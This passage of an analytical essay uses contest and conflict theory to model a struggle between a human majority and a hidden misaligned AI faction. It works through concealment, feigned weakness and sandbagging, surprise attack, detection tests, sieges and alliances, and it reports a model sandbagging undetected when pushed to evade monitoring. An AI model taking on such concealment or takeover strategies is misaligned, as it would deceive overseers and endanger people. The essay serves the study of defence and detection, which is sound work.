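In most of the models so far, the majority knows that a faction exists and how strong it is. In practice, the majority might know neither, since a misaligned faction would have good reason to stay hidden until it was ready to fight.

### A faction that may not exist

This example again uses the common pool at m = 1. The majority assigns probability q to the existence of a faction with a share r of the resources, and it must choose its fighting effort, F2, before finding out whether the faction exists. The majority has resources of 1 − r either way. If the faction exists, it knows what the majority believes and puts all its resources into fighting.

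Without a faction, the majority keeps its whole output, 1 − r − F2. With one, it keeps only the fraction F2/(r + F2). Writing T for r + F2, its expected income is

(1 − q × r/T) × (1 − T)

This is largest at T = sqrt(qr). The majority therefore spends sqrt(qr) − r, and a real faction takes r/T, which equals sqrt(r/q). For a faction with 1% of the resources, out of 100 units in total, the results are:

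| Majority's belief that the faction exists | Majority's effort | Real faction's share | Majority's income if the faction is real | Majority's income if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 10% | 81 | – |
| 25% | 4 | 20% | 76 | 95 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 31.6% | 66.2 | 96.8 |
| 4% | 1 | 50% | 49 | 98 |

The formulas and the table are calculations, not published results. As with a fixed prize, the majority defends less when it doubts that a faction exists, so the faction gains from that doubt. If the majority halves the probability it assigns to the faction's existence, the faction's share rises as much as it would if the faction doubled its resources. When that probability is 4%, a faction with one unit of resources takes half of the pool. It would need 25 units to take half if the majority knew it existed.

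The majority's income has the same expression as in the case of a partly secure economy, with q in place of the exposed fraction of output. A majority that is 75% sure it has no enemy will arm as lightly as one that has secured 75% of its output, even though none of its own output is secure.

The faction should put all its resources into fighting if q/(1 + q)² is at least r. For a 1% faction, this holds when suspicion is at least about 1.02%. Below this level, the majority is almost unarmed, and the faction can put some resources into production and still take 1/(1 + q) of the pool, or about 99%.

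Spending little is reasonable if the doubt is well founded. A majority that correctly puts the probability at 4% expects an income of 96 units, compared with 89.6 if it always spent 9 units to be safe. The danger is that q may be low because the faction has worked to keep it low.

The most extreme results should not be taken literally, because they come from setting one unit of effort against another in the ratio form, and a real majority has defences for other reasons. If it already kept 4 units against human criminals that worked equally well against AI systems, the faction in the last row would take 20% instead of 50%. The majority in the model also cannot add to its effort once an attack has begun.

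A very large stake partly offsets the majority's doubt about the danger. With a fixed prize worth 100 times the two sides' combined resources, a faction with 1% of those resources has a 1% chance of winning when the majority is certain of the danger. Its chance rises to 2% if the majority gives the danger a probability of 25%, to 5% if that probability is 4%, and to 10% if it is 1%. So the square-root advantage that disappeared when the majority had everything to lose can return if the majority doesn't believe in the danger.

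### When each side's stake is secret

Most of the published theory concerns a milder kind of ignorance, in which both sides know they are in a contest but neither knows how much the other values winning or what the other's cost of effort is.

Wärneryd (2010), in *Informational Aspects of Conflict*, works through a case that has an exact solution. Each side's stake is high or low with equal probability, each knows only its own, and success follows the ratio form with m = 1. With stakes of 100 and 300, his formulas give these efforts:

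| Stakes | Efforts if both stakes are public | Efforts if each stake is private |
|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 25 and 25 | 21.9 and 21.9 |
| 100 and 300 | 18.8 and 56.3 | 21.9 and 65.6 |
| 300 and 300 | 75 and 75 | 65.6 and 65.6 |

Secrecy makes equal sides fight less hard, because each might be facing an opponent of different strength, and it makes unequal sides fight harder. Averaged over all pairings, total effort is 87.5 with or without secrecy. *Rent Seeking with Private Values* (Malueg and Yates, 2004) studies a slightly more general model and finds that players bid less aggressively when a lopsided match is more likely. It also finds that players are indifferent between the private contest and the public one, so on average nobody gains from secrecy that both sides share.

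The majority's problem is more one-sided than this, because a faction could learn a lot about the majority from public sources. In *Effort levels in a Cournot Nash contest with asymmetric information* (1998), Terrance Hurley and Jason Shogren found that when only one player is uninformed, that player makes less effort as its uncertainty about the opponent grows, which reduces its average chance of success. For example, a side with a stake of 100 puts in 25 units of effort against an opponent whose stake is known to be 100, but only 21.4 against one whose stake is equally likely to be 40 or 160 (calculated from the conditions for each side's best effort). It puts in less because extra effort is hardly needed against the weaker opponent and achieves little against the stronger one.

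In a companion paper, *Asymmetric information contests* (1998), Hurley and Shogren found that players who value the prize relatively little can have a better chance of winning it when information is private, so the prize can go to the side that values it less.

General results are harder to get. Wärneryd notes that his example has an exact solution only because the two stakes are equally likely. Fey (2008), in *Rent-seeking contests with incomplete information*, proved that an equilibrium exists when each player's type is drawn from a uniform distribution. Wasser (2013), in *Incomplete Information in Rent-seeking Contests*, proved that one exists when costs of effort are private, even if each player's cost is drawn from a different distribution. None of these models allows for the possibility that there is no opponent, which matters most for a majority that has never seen a faction.

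### A prize that only one side can value

A faction might also know more than the majority about what they are fighting over. Suppose both want a server whose contents only the faction has seen, and the contents are equally likely to be worth 100 or 400 to the winner. By Wärneryd's formulas, the majority spends 56.3 units. The faction spends 18.8 if the contents are worth 100 and 93.8 if they are worth 400.

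The majority wins 56.3% of the time, but its chance of winning is higher when the server is worth little (75%) than when it is worth a lot (37.5%). The majority's average net gain is 56.3 units, and the faction's is 81.3. If both had known the server's value, each would have gained 62.5 units.

*Information in conflicts* (Wärneryd, 2003) gives conditions under which, when only one side knows the value of the prize, the uninformed side is more likely to win. It also shows that in a ratio-form contest with m = 1, the two sides together spend less than if both or neither knew the value. The uninformed side is still worse off than the informed one, so each side would like to learn the value. But if both learn it, they are on average no better off than if neither had.

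Einy, Haimanko and colleagues (2014) extended the results to a broader class of contests and found that the less informed player's higher chance of winning does not carry over to contests with more than two players. This difference also depends on how decisive the contest is, as *Common-value contests with asymmetric information* (Wärneryd, 2013) showed that the two sides win equally often in an all-pay auction.

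A side therefore gains from privately knowing the prize, but much less than it gains when its opponent thinks it doesn't exist. In the server example, private knowledge raises the faction's net gain by 30%. In the common pool, a 1% faction's income rises from 9 units to 49 when the other side puts the chance that it exists at 4% instead of 100%.

### Reasons to look weak

A side that expects to fight again may *sandbag*, or hold back to seem weaker than it is. In Münster (2009), *Repeated Contests with Asymmetric Information*, able contestants sometimes make little effort in an early round so that their opponents will try less hard later. Sandbagging reduces total effort and leaves the contestants better off than in two unrelated contests.

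Hörner and Sahuguet (2007), in *Costly Signalling in Auctions*, found a similar pattern in an auction where bidders lose part of every bid. Bidders who place a moderate value on the prize bluff by bidding high, then drop out if challenged. Those who value it highly sometimes bid low so that their rival will also bid low. So a side that couldn't sustain a long fight has the most reason to look strong.

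OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model could underperform on purpose, or sandbag, without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its monitoring of Claude Opus 5 had found no sandbagging.

*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) connects the fight to the negotiations before it. Its contest model has the same form as the worked example, but with a fixed prize and no budgets. If the two sides' costs are equal and an opponent who isn't strong makes no effort, the strong side wins with probability 1/(1 + q), which equals the share a faction takes of the common pool when it has resources to spare. Slantchev proved that a side's payoff from fighting falls as its opponent becomes more convinced of its strength, and named the result after Sun Tzu.

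Before the fight, however, a side gets better terms if its opponent thinks it is strong. In Slantchev's bargaining model, one side demands part of the prize. The other accepts, or refuses and decides whether to prepare for war. Suppose that a strong faction would win 90% of the time against an unprepared majority and 60% against a prepared one, while a weak faction would win 20% or 15%. War costs each side 5% of the prize, and preparing costs the majority another 10%. In one equilibrium, calculated from his formulas, a strong faction has two options:

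| Demand | Chance that the majority refuses | Majority's response if it refuses | Value to a strong faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of the prize | 88% | Prepares and fights | 57.4% |
| 39% of the prize | 40% | Fights unprepared | 57.4% |

A weak faction always makes the smaller demand, and a strong one sometimes does the same to appear weak. If the majority initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the faction is strong, a strong faction makes the smaller demand a quarter of the time. If the majority initially puts that chance at 25%, a strong faction does so three quarters of the time. The smaller demand is therefore poor evidence that a faction is weak.

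Slantchev found that a strong faction feigns weakness less often when the majority would suffer more from being unprepared against a strong opponent, because the majority then prepares on slighter suspicion.

Slantchev's historical example is China's entry into the Korean War. In late November 1950, the US Far East Command estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in North Korea. China had moved in more than 300,000 troops, who marched through the mountains and hid by day. Their counterattack defeated an offensive that General MacArthur had expected to be over by Christmas. By hiding its troops, China gained surprise but gave up the chance to deter the advance. Slantchev accepts that war may have been unavoidable by then, in which case deterrence was no longer possible.

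### Reasons to look strong

Contestants sometimes do better by looking strong than by hiding their strength. In Barbieri and Serena (2025), *Repeated Contests with Commitment Types*, some contestants are automatons that always fight all-in. Rational contestants imitate them in early rounds because a reputation for fighting this way intimidates later rivals. The difference from Münster's model lies partly in how a rival responds when it expects a hard fight. Looking strong helps if the rival would give up, but looking weak may be better if it would arm instead.

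A visible commitment can also prevent a contest. In the earlier example with stakes of 900 for the majority and 100 for a faction, the majority's net gain was 729. If the majority irrevocably commits 100 units first, the faction does best to spend nothing, and the majority gains 800 (calculated from Wärneryd's formulas). This works only if the faction sees the commitment. Wärneryd illustrates the point with the film *Dr Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine to deter attack but doesn't tell anyone about it.

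He also points out that a powerful side has reason to reveal itself, so observers could come to read silence as a sign of weakness. This argument works better for states than for a faction whose existence is in doubt. If most silent AI systems are harmless, observers can learn little from silence about the few that are not.

Secrecy can also prevent a settlement that both sides would prefer. In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when they could agree on a similar outcome and avoid the losses of war. One of his two answers is that they have private information about their capabilities and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. Without that incentive, the two sides could tell each other what they know. His other answer concerns promises that a state cannot credibly make.

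Wärneryd's survey gives a simple example of why rivals may not reveal their strength honestly. Each side is strong or weak, a strong side always beats a weak one, and fighting destroys part of the prize. If a settlement is sure to prevent fighting, a weak side loses nothing by claiming to be strong, so the terms cannot depend on strength. A strong side that expects a weak opponent will then refuse the settlement unless fighting would destroy enough of the prize. This makes settlement harder when strong opponents are rare. If 80% of opponents are weak, peace is guaranteed only if fighting would destroy at least 44% of the prize, compared with 17% if 20% are weak.

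The worked model gives a similar result, again by calculation. A faction with 1% of the resources that reveals itself could ask for up to 19 of the 100 units that both sides would produce in peace, since the majority would keep only 81 by fighting. If the faction attacks from hiding, it gets 19 units when the majority's suspicion is 25%, and more when suspicion is lower. Below 25%, a surprise attack therefore gets the faction more than any deal the majority would accept. Above 25%, the faction could do better by coming forward, if it trusted the majority to keep its word. The threshold is the same for any faction with up to 16% of the resources.

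Kovenock, Morath and Münster (2015), in *Information sharing in contests*, studied firms that could reveal private information before competing. A firm deciding alone always did better by keeping its information private. When the firms' values for winning were independent, an industry-wide agreement to share could still arise, and it lowered expected effort. A hidden faction could hardly join such an agreement without revealing itself.

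### What better detection is worth

Suppose the majority thinks there is a 25% chance that a 1% faction exists, and it can run a test before choosing its effort. The test never raises a false alarm but may miss a real faction. If the test finds a faction, the majority spends 9 units. If it finds nothing, the majority considers a faction less likely and spends less than it would have without the test.

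| Chance of catching a real faction | Suspicion after a clean result | Share taken by a missed faction | Average share taken by a real faction | Gain in majority's expected income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 25% | 20% | 20% | – |
| 50% | 14.3% | 26.5% | 18.2% | 0.9 |
| 80% | 6.3% | 40% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 95% | 1.6% | 78.1% | 13.4% | 3.3 |
| 100% | 0% | – | 10% | 4.25 |

A perfect test is worth 4.25 units, slightly more than the 4 that the majority would spend on defence without it. A test that catches 80% of factions gives less than half of that benefit, because the factions it misses face a majority that has relaxed. Most of the value comes from the last improvements in reliability. False alarms reduce it further. If the 80% test also raised an alarm in 10% of cases where no faction existed, its value would fall from 2.0 units to 1.5. (All the figures for detection are calculations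 from the worked model.)

The value of a perfect test also depends on how suspicious the majority is initially. It is highest at a suspicion of about 28%, and zero if the majority is already certain. At 4% it is still 2.2 units, more than twice what the majority would then spend on defence. A majority that doubts the danger has little reason to arm, so it can gain more from looking for a faction than from preparing to fight one.

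In these calculations, the majority uses what it learns from finding the faction only to decide how hard to fight. If it could also switch off any faction it found, without using any resources and before a fight began, the 80% test would be worth 5.6 units instead of 2.0, and a perfect test would be worth 8.75 instead of 4.25.

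## Contests fought over several battles

A single fight settles most of the contests discussed so far. A conflict with a misaligned faction could be a series of battles. For example, the faction might lose its servers at one cloud provider, keep them at a second and break into a third. Each result changes what the next battle is worth to both sides, and so how hard they fight.

### Solving a series from the end

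In *Primaries and the New Hampshire Effect*, Klumpp and Polborn (2005) modelled US presidential primaries as a series of state elections. Candidates spend money in each state, and whoever wins most of the states gets the nomination. Their simplest case has three states, two equal candidates and the ratio form with m = 1. One can solve this case, for example with a prize of 100, by working backwards from the last state.

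If each side has won one battle, the third battle decides the contest. It is the same as the opening example, so each side spends 25 and has a net gain of 25.

If side 1 won the first battle, it gets 100 by winning the second. If it loses the second, it enters a third battle worth 25 to each side, so its stake in the second is the difference, 75. Side 2 reaches the third battle if it wins the second and gets nothing if it loses, so its stake is 25. Efforts are proportional to stakes, so side 1 wins the second battle 75% of the time.

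After the first battle, being ahead is worth 67.2 and being behind is worth 1.6. Both sides therefore start out fighting for 65.6.

| Score | Side 1 fights for | Side 2 fights for | Side 1's effort | Side 2's effort | Side 1's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 65.6 | 65.6 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 50% |
| 1–0 | 75 | 25 | 14.1 | 4.7 | 75% |
| 1–1 | 100 | 100 | 25 | 25 | 50% |

The side that wins the first battle wins the series 87.5% of the time. It has a three-in-four chance of winning the second battle and, if it loses that, an even chance of winning the third. If every battle were a coin toss, the figure would be 75%. The other 12.5 points come from *momentum*, the rise in a side's chance of winning the next battle because it won the last one. Momentum here comes from the discouragement effect, not from confidence. The loser of the first battle cuts its effort from 16.4 to 4.7 because another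 win would only bring it level, and it would then have to fight a third battle that takes a lot of effort.

Containing a faction early therefore has benefits beyond its direct effect. Raising a side's chance of winning the first battle by one percentage point raises its chance of winning the series by 0.75 points, compared with 0.5 points if the later battles were coin tosses (calculated from the same figures).

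The effect is much larger in longer series. Klumpp and Polborn found that the winner of the first battle goes on to win a series of 99 battles 90.5% of the time, compared with about 54% if each battle were a coin toss. More than half of all expected spending goes into the first battle, however long the series is. They note that in 1980 George Bush and Ronald Reagan spent roughly three quarters of their campaign budgets in states that voted before the end of March, although those states had less than a fifth of the delegates.

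Momentum also grows with decisiveness. The figures for m = 2 are calculated from the same model.

| m | Leader's chance in the second battle | First winner's chance of taking the series |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 56% | 78% |
| 1 | 75% | 87.5% |
| 2 or more | 100% | 100% |

At m = 2, equal sides in a third battle would together spend as much as the prize is worth. Neither side gains anything by reaching that battle, so the loser of the first battle gives up.

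### A series between unequal sides

According to Klumpp and Polborn, the better campaigner almost always wins a long enough series of elections, but the weaker candidate often wins when all the elections are held on one day. A series also favors the side with more at stake. In a single contest with stakes of 900 for the majority and 100 for the faction, the faction wins 10% of the time. In a best-of-three contest, solved by the same backward method, it wins only 0.2% of the time. The majority's net gain rises from 729 to 893 because the faction hardly fights.

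If the faction wins the first battle, its chance of winning the series rises from 0.2% to 21%. It goes no higher because the majority responds by raising its effort from 2.4 units to 77. In this model, an early win is very unlikely but extremely valuable to the faction, even before counting any captured servers it could use in the next battle.

These results leave out budgets and assume that both sides know the current score and benefit from any effort they save. But a faction on stolen servers gains almost nothing by holding back, so it might commit everything regardless of the score. Its chance in each battle would then depend only on the majority's effort.

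### Races and tugs-of-war

A best-of-three contest is a short *race*, in which the first side to reach a set number of wins takes the prize. Much of the theory began with models of firms racing for patents, including those of Harris and Vickers in the 1980s. In *A Theory of Rivalry*, Rasmusen (1989) examined whether the side that is behind tries harder. In his model, a side can be ahead, level or behind. Both sides make the most effort when they are level, and otherwise the leader makes more effort than the follower in every period but the last. Catching up improves the follower's position but leads to the hardest fighting, which the leader avoids by staying ahead.

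In 2009, Konrad and Kovenock studied races in which each battle is an all-pay auction. Such battles have the same effect as an m of 2 or more, so in a best-of-three contest between equal sides, the side that wins the first battle wins the contest.

In a *tug-of-war*, by contrast, a side's lead can be undone. Each victory moves a marker one step towards the winner's end, and the war continues until the marker reaches either end. *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2005) again models each battle as an all-pay auction, and proves that effort concentrates on at most two neighbouring positions, called "tipping states". Where these lie depends on the sides' relative strength, their distance from final victory and how heavily they discount the future.

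Suppose two equal sides start level and each needs a lead of three battles to win. They fight hard in the first battle. The loser then stops fighting, because winning the next battle would only bring it back to level, where another hard fight would use up everything it hoped to gain. The winner takes the next two battles unopposed. A long lull after a fierce battle may therefore mean that one side has already lost.

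With stakes of 900 and 100 and a discount of 10% per battle, the tipping state moves to the edge. The faction fights only when it is one step from final victory, and even there it wins 8.5% of the time. Both examples are calculated from the standard solution of the all-pay auction. A faction that gives up ground without resistance is not necessarily harmless, since it might still fight if it got within reach of winning.

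### What keeps a trailing side fighting

A side that is behind has more reason to fight if each battle has a prize of its own, such as a data centre that the winner keeps whatever happens later. In the best-of-three example, a prize of 25 for each battle would lower the leader's chance in the second one from 75% to 62.5%. Mago, Sheremeta and Yates (2012), in *Best-of-Three Contest Experiments*, derived the size of prize at which momentum disappears:

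d = m × v / (2 − m)

where d is the prize for a single battle and v is the prize for the series. At m = 1 the two must be equal, so a few captured servers would not do much to keep a faction fighting for control of everything. In an all-pay auction, even a small battle prize stops the trailing side from giving up completely. With d = 20 and v = 100, it wins the second battle about 8% of the time instead of never.

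The economist Alan Gelder has modelled how a terrible final defeat can lead to a last stand. Delaying the defeat must also be valuable, because a larger loss that both sides face raises their stakes in the same proportion. Suppose that neither side gains anything by winning a best-of-three contest, but the loser suffers a loss of 100. At m = 1, the leader again fights for 75 and the trailing side for 25. If anything that happens one battle later counts only half as much, the leader fights for 37.5 and the trailing side for 62.5, because winning would at least postpone its destruction. The trailing side then becomes the favourite in that battle. This reversal happens once each battle of delay reduces the loss by more than a third (again a calculation). A faction that expected deletion and valued every extra month of running could behave like this.

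The discouragement effect also depends on the same player having to fight the next battle. Suppose instead that each side is a team, a different member fights each battle, and every member values the team's victory at 100. At 1–0, the leading team's member secures 100 by winning and leaves the team with an even chance by losing, so the stake is 50. The trailing team's member can turn certain defeat into an even chance by winning, so that stake is also 50. Teammates would fight any third battle, so the effort it requires doesn't reduce either stake. The second battle is therefore even, and the first win creates no momentum. Qiang Fu, Jingfeng Lu and Yue Pan published a general version of this result in 2015.

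An aligned majority might resemble such a team if one company defended its cloud servers, another defended the power grid, and each cared about the outcome of the whole conflict. Copies of one AI model would also be such a team if each tried to conserve only its own effort. If every copy tried to conserve the faction's total resources, the faction would act as a single player and could be discouraged.

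### When the winner becomes harder to remove

In the models so far, fighting is weaker when the sides are unequal. Mehlum and Moene (2011), in *The battle of regimes*, found that it is stronger when the sides fight repeatedly over who governs. They wrote during the Arab uprisings of that year, when apparently weak oppositions were mobilising against long-established rulers. In their model, the winner of each battle rules until the next one and can fight that battle with fewer resources. Each side therefore fights both for the immediate benefits of power and to have this advantage in future battles rather than face it.

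The table applies their equations to two otherwise identical sides, with ruling worth 100 per period, m = 1 and both sides discounting the future by 10% per battle. The figures are calculations, not published results.

| Ruler's cost of fighting, relative to the challenger's | Ruler's chance of staying in power | Total value of winning | Spending per side | Spending per side if there were only one battle |
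|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Half | 67% | 143 | 31.7 | 22.2 |
| A quarter | 80% | 217 | 34.8 | 16 |
| A ninth | 90% | 357 | 32.1 | 9 |

A challenger with a 10% chance of winning still spends more than it would in an even fight over a single period. If a ruler could never be removed, winning would be worth 1,000.

An advantage in office makes the prize larger for both sides even if only one of them would have it, because that side wants to gain it and the other wants to deny it. Mehlum and Moene show that this prospect may provoke so much resistance that a weak challenger ends up worse off, and would do better to commit not to use the advantage. If nobody could dislodge a small faction once it had taken control, a majority that understood this would have a strong reason to fight hard from the beginning.

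### When one side has to win every battle

A faction with a 10% chance of winning each battle would win a best-of-three contest 2.8% of the time. If it needed to win only one of three battles, its chance would be 27.1%. The number of victories each side needs can therefore matter more than momentum.

Deck and Sheremeta (2012), in *Fight or Flight?*, call this second kind of series a siege. The attacker wins the whole contest if it wins any one battle, so the defender has to win them all. Each battle is an all-pay auction. Repelling an attack only lets the defender face the next one, so the more attacks it expects, the less the current battle is worth to it. With n battles, the defender gives up at the start if its stake is no more than n − 1 times the attacker's.

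With stakes of 900 for the majority and 100 for the faction, their formulas give these results:

| Attacks to repel | Majority's chance of repelling them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 94% |
| 3 | 82% |
| 6 | 59% |
| 9 | 19% |
| 10 or more | 0%, because it gives up at once |

A larger stake helps the majority a lot. If its stake were 100 times the faction's, the majority would repel ten attacks about 95% of the time.

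Deck and Sheremeta note that their players have no budgets and suggest this is one reason real attacks are less common than the model implies. A faction with few resources could not keep up a long siege. The model also lets the attacker try again after every failure. If a failed attack revealed where the faction was running and the majority could shut it down, the majority, like the attacker, would need to win only once. Tracing an attack to its source may therefore be worth more than repelling it.

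### How people play a series

Mago and colleagues had 108 students play 20 best-of-three contests, each against a new opponent. When single battles carried no prize, the winner of the first battle won the second 61% of the time, compared with 75% in theory. At the 61% rate, the first winner would win about 80% of the series, compared with 87.5% in theory and 75% if winning the first battle gave no momentum.

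The experiment also tested whether winning makes players more confident. In a version with m = 0.4 and a prize of 25 for each battle, the theory predicts no momentum, and spending in the second round was almost the same for the first round's winners (24.4) and losers (23.3). In the two versions where the theory predicts momentum, the winners spent between a fifth and a third more than the losers. Mago and colleagues concluded that incentives, rather than psychology, caused the momentum. Descamps, Ke and Page (2022) did find a psychological effect when players performed a real task instead of choosing a number.

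Evidence from real primaries is also mixed. According to *Voters have up to 5 times more influence in early primaries* (2011), Brian Knight and Nathan Schiff used daily polls to estimate how voters respond to early results. Vanderbilt University's *The momentum myth* (2019) describes a study of more than 325,000 interviews from 2016, which found that staggering the primaries did not affect the outcome. Both studies concern voters' reactions, so neither directly tests how much candidates spend.

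In Deck and Sheremeta's siege experiment, 96 students each played 20 contests, half as attacker and half as defender. The attacker's prize was always 50.

| Defender's prize | Battles | Defender's predicted chance | Actual success rate | Defender's average net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 3 | 31% | 41% | −6.7 |
| 100 | 3 | 0% | 29% | −7.5 |
| 150 | 4 | 0% | 27% | −17.4 |

Defenders spent nothing in less than 5% of the cases where, according to the theory, they should have. They also defended harder as the end approached, and on average this persistence lost them money. If people running the majority's defences were equally stubborn, a faction could not rely on wearing them down.

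Many attackers saved their strength for one large attack. In nearly half of the sieges that lasted at least three battles, the largest attack was at least ten times the size of the next largest. A series of small attacks would therefore be poor evidence that a faction was weak.

*The tug-of-war in the laboratory* (Deck and Sheremeta, 2018) reports an experiment on the other kind of long conflict. Players often bid less than predicted in the first battle and more afterwards, and their bids tended to rise as the war went on. Increasing the lead needed for victory reduced bids more than a smaller prize or greater impatience did, although theory predicted the same effect from all three. Chowdhury and colleagues note that overspending did not fade with practice in either the siege or the tug-of-war, although it usually does in single contests.

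People therefore seem to fight too little at the start of a tug-of-war, when, in theory, the most is at stake, and too much later on. A majority with the same habits would put too little effort into early containment and then need a great deal to recover.

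## Contests among three or more factions

Every conflict discussed so far has had two sides, even where one was a coalition. But two misaligned AI systems might have different goals, or a misaligned system might face two states that are also hostile to each other. Game theorists usually introduce such conflicts with the *truel*, a duel among three people. Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, traces it to a 1946 puzzle book. The economist Martin Shubik later named it.

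### Missing on purpose

In the classic case, A hits a target one time in three, B two times in three, and C every time. They take turns firing one shot each, in the order A, B, C, until only one is left. Each wants to be the survivor and may fire into the ground instead of at an opponent.

If C gets a turn while all three are alive, it shoots B, because B is a better shot than A. B knows this and shoots at C first. Neither has a reason to shoot at A while the other is alive, so A will probably end up in a duel with one of them.

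A has the first shot in that duel if it has not yet hit anyone. Against C, A then wins with probability 1/3, because C will not miss. Against B, A wins at once with probability 1/3, and with probability 2/9 both miss and the duel starts again. A's chance of winning, w, therefore satisfies w = 1/3 + (2/9)w, which gives w = 3/7. If B has the first shot instead, A's chance is only 1/7.

Suppose that A fires into the ground. B then hits C two times in three, which leaves A with a chance of 3/7. Otherwise C kills B, which leaves A with a chance of 1/3. A's overall chance is

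(2/3 × 3/7) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 25/63

or 39.7%. B survives with probability 24/63 (38.1%) and C with probability 14/63 (22.2%). If A aimed at C, its chance would fall to 31.2%, because a hit would give B the first shot in the duel. If it aimed at B, its chance would be 26.5%, because a hit would leave it facing C's next shot.

In 1975 D. Marc Kilgour analysed the general case of truels with a fixed firing order. *Survival of the strongest in a sequential truel* summarises his results as showing that the weakest player has the best odds for many combinations of accuracies.

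### Other rules for the truel

The table keeps the same three shooters and changes the rules. Apart from the first row, the figures are calculations.

| Rules | A (hits 1/3) | B (hits 2/3) | C (never misses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order A, B, C | 39.7% | 38.1% | 22.2% |
| Random order | 29.2% | 33.3% | 37.5% |
| Random order, targets also random | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50% |
| All fire at once, each at its strongest opponent | 77.8% | 0% | 14.8% |
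| Random order, B and C agree to shoot A first | 5.6% | 44.4% | 50% |

In the random-order version, which Shubik proposed in 1954, A does better to shoot at C than to miss on purpose. A no longer has the best odds of surviving, but it still does much better than it would if everyone chose targets at random. The weakest shooter can have the best odds under random order if the accuracies are closer together. With accuracies of 80%, 60% and 40%, Shubik found survival chances of 30%, 33% and 37%, respectively.

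When all three fire at once, C kills B in the first round, while A and B both shoot at C. A is often the only survivor, and 7.4% of the time no one survives.

A pact between the two strongest shooters removes A's advantage. But each of them would do better to break it:

| | C's chance | B's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the pact | 50% | 44.4% |
| Only C breaks it | 57.5% | 24.4% |
| Only B breaks it | 30% | 53.3% |
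| Neither keeps it | 37.5% | 33.3% |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The weakest shooter's good odds depend on its opponents having no way to enforce a promise.

*Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) analyzes three-way duels in which players never miss and each would rather one opponent died than the other. If ammunition lasts for several rounds, exactly one player survives in equilibrium when they fire in a fixed order, and none survive when they fire simultaneously. If each has one bullet and the order is fixed, the third player could fire without fear of a reply. So in most cases the first fires into the air, the second kills the third, and two survive.

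When rounds are limited, the weakest shooter may also do better at some stage by helping the middle shooter against the strongest, according to the review of ordinary (non-quantum) truels in *Quantum two and three person duels*.

Bossert and his co-authors also found that the player whom both others would rather spare usually has an advantage. In the fixed-order game with several rounds, that player is the sole survivor. Humans might benefit in the same way if two AI systems regarded each other as the main threat, though an AI system might also want what humans have.

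A truel also assumes that the loser's strength disappears. Amengual and Toral, in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, compare this with a version in which a hit converts the target to the shooter's side. With accuracies of 100%, 80% and 50%, the weakest player wins 36% of the time and the strongest 29% when hits eliminate the target. When hits convert the target, the weakest wins 23% of the time and the strongest 39%. An AI faction that defeats another might take over its servers, so the conversion version may be closer to a conflict among AI factions.

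### When the third side drops out

Firing in a truel uses up no resources. When fighting does use up resources, a weak third side may do best to stay out, even at m = 1, where both sides in a two-sided contest would always fight.

Take the ratio form with a fixed prize, and call the total effort of all sides X. A side with stake V gains V(X − x)/X² from another unit of effort, where x is what it already spends. Its first unit is therefore worth V/X, and the side enters only if V is greater than X. Two sides with stakes V1 and V2 spend V1 × V2/(V1 + V2) between them, so a third side joins only if

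V3 > V1 × V2 / (V1 + V2)

This is a case of a general condition for any number of players. Franke, Kanzow and colleagues (2009) state the condition in *Effort Maximization in Asymmetric N-Person Contest Games* and credit it to Stein (2002), in *Asymmetric Rent-Seeking with More than Two Contestants*, and others. At least two players are always active.

If the first two sides each have a stake of 100, the threshold is 50. The last column, also calculated, shows how the third side would do against only one of them.

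| Third side's stake | Its chance against both | Its chance against one |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0% | 28.6% |
| 60 | 9.1% | 37.5% |
| 100 | 33.3% | 50% |
| 200 | 60% | 66.7% |

The same condition applies to stakes divided by costs. If two AI factions and a human side all had a stake of 100, the humans would drop out once each unit of effort cost them at least twice what it cost the AI factions. But a human side fighting for survival could have a much larger stake, and it would not drop out merely because fighting was difficult.

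Sides drop out even more readily in the difference form. Ewerhart and Sun found that with several players and a low or intermediate k, at most one player makes any effort. *The Power of Passivity in the Hirshleifer Contest Under Small Noise* proves that when k is high enough, every player whose stake is below the second-highest is certain to stay out.

In the common pool, by contrast, a division among the large sides hurts a small faction, because a side that does not fight loses whatever it produces. As noted earlier, a faction with 1% of the resources takes 10% of the pool from a united majority, which commits only 9 of its 99 units to fighting. If the majority splits into two rival states with 49.5 units each, the same equations show each state committing about 25 units, mainly to counter the other. The faction's share falls to 2%, and its income falls from 9 units to about 1.

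The two states' combined income falls from 81 to 48 in the process. The result assumes that weapons built to fight another state work equally well against rogue software. If they don't, the states could exhaust their resources and still be exposed to the faction. One state might even shelter the faction as an ally.

### Joining forces and turning on each other

*On the Formation of Alliances in Conflict and Contests* (Skaperdas, 1998) examines whether two sides do better by pooling their strength against a third and then fighting each other for everything, or by fighting a three-way contest. Skaperdas found that when the players' arms are already fixed, two of the three ally if and only if the contest function has increasing returns, and that the two weaker players tend to ally against the strongest.

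With three equally armed sides and the ratio form, increasing returns means that m is above 1. At m = 1, two allies beat the third side two times in three and then have an even chance against each other, so each ends up with 33.3%, the same as without an alliance. At m = 2, they win the first fight 80% of the time and each ends up with 40%. At m = 0.5, each gets only 29.3%. (Free-riding would reduce the gain, but Skaperdas's players have no effort to withhold.)

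*Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) applies the ratio form to three rulers who share the benefits of office in proportion to their power. Any of them can start a fight, and the losers are permanently removed from power. One of the paper's examples is the Soviet leadership after Lenin. Stalin allied with Kamenev and Zinoviev against Trotsky, then with Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky against Kamenev and Zinoviev, and finally turned on Bukharin's group.

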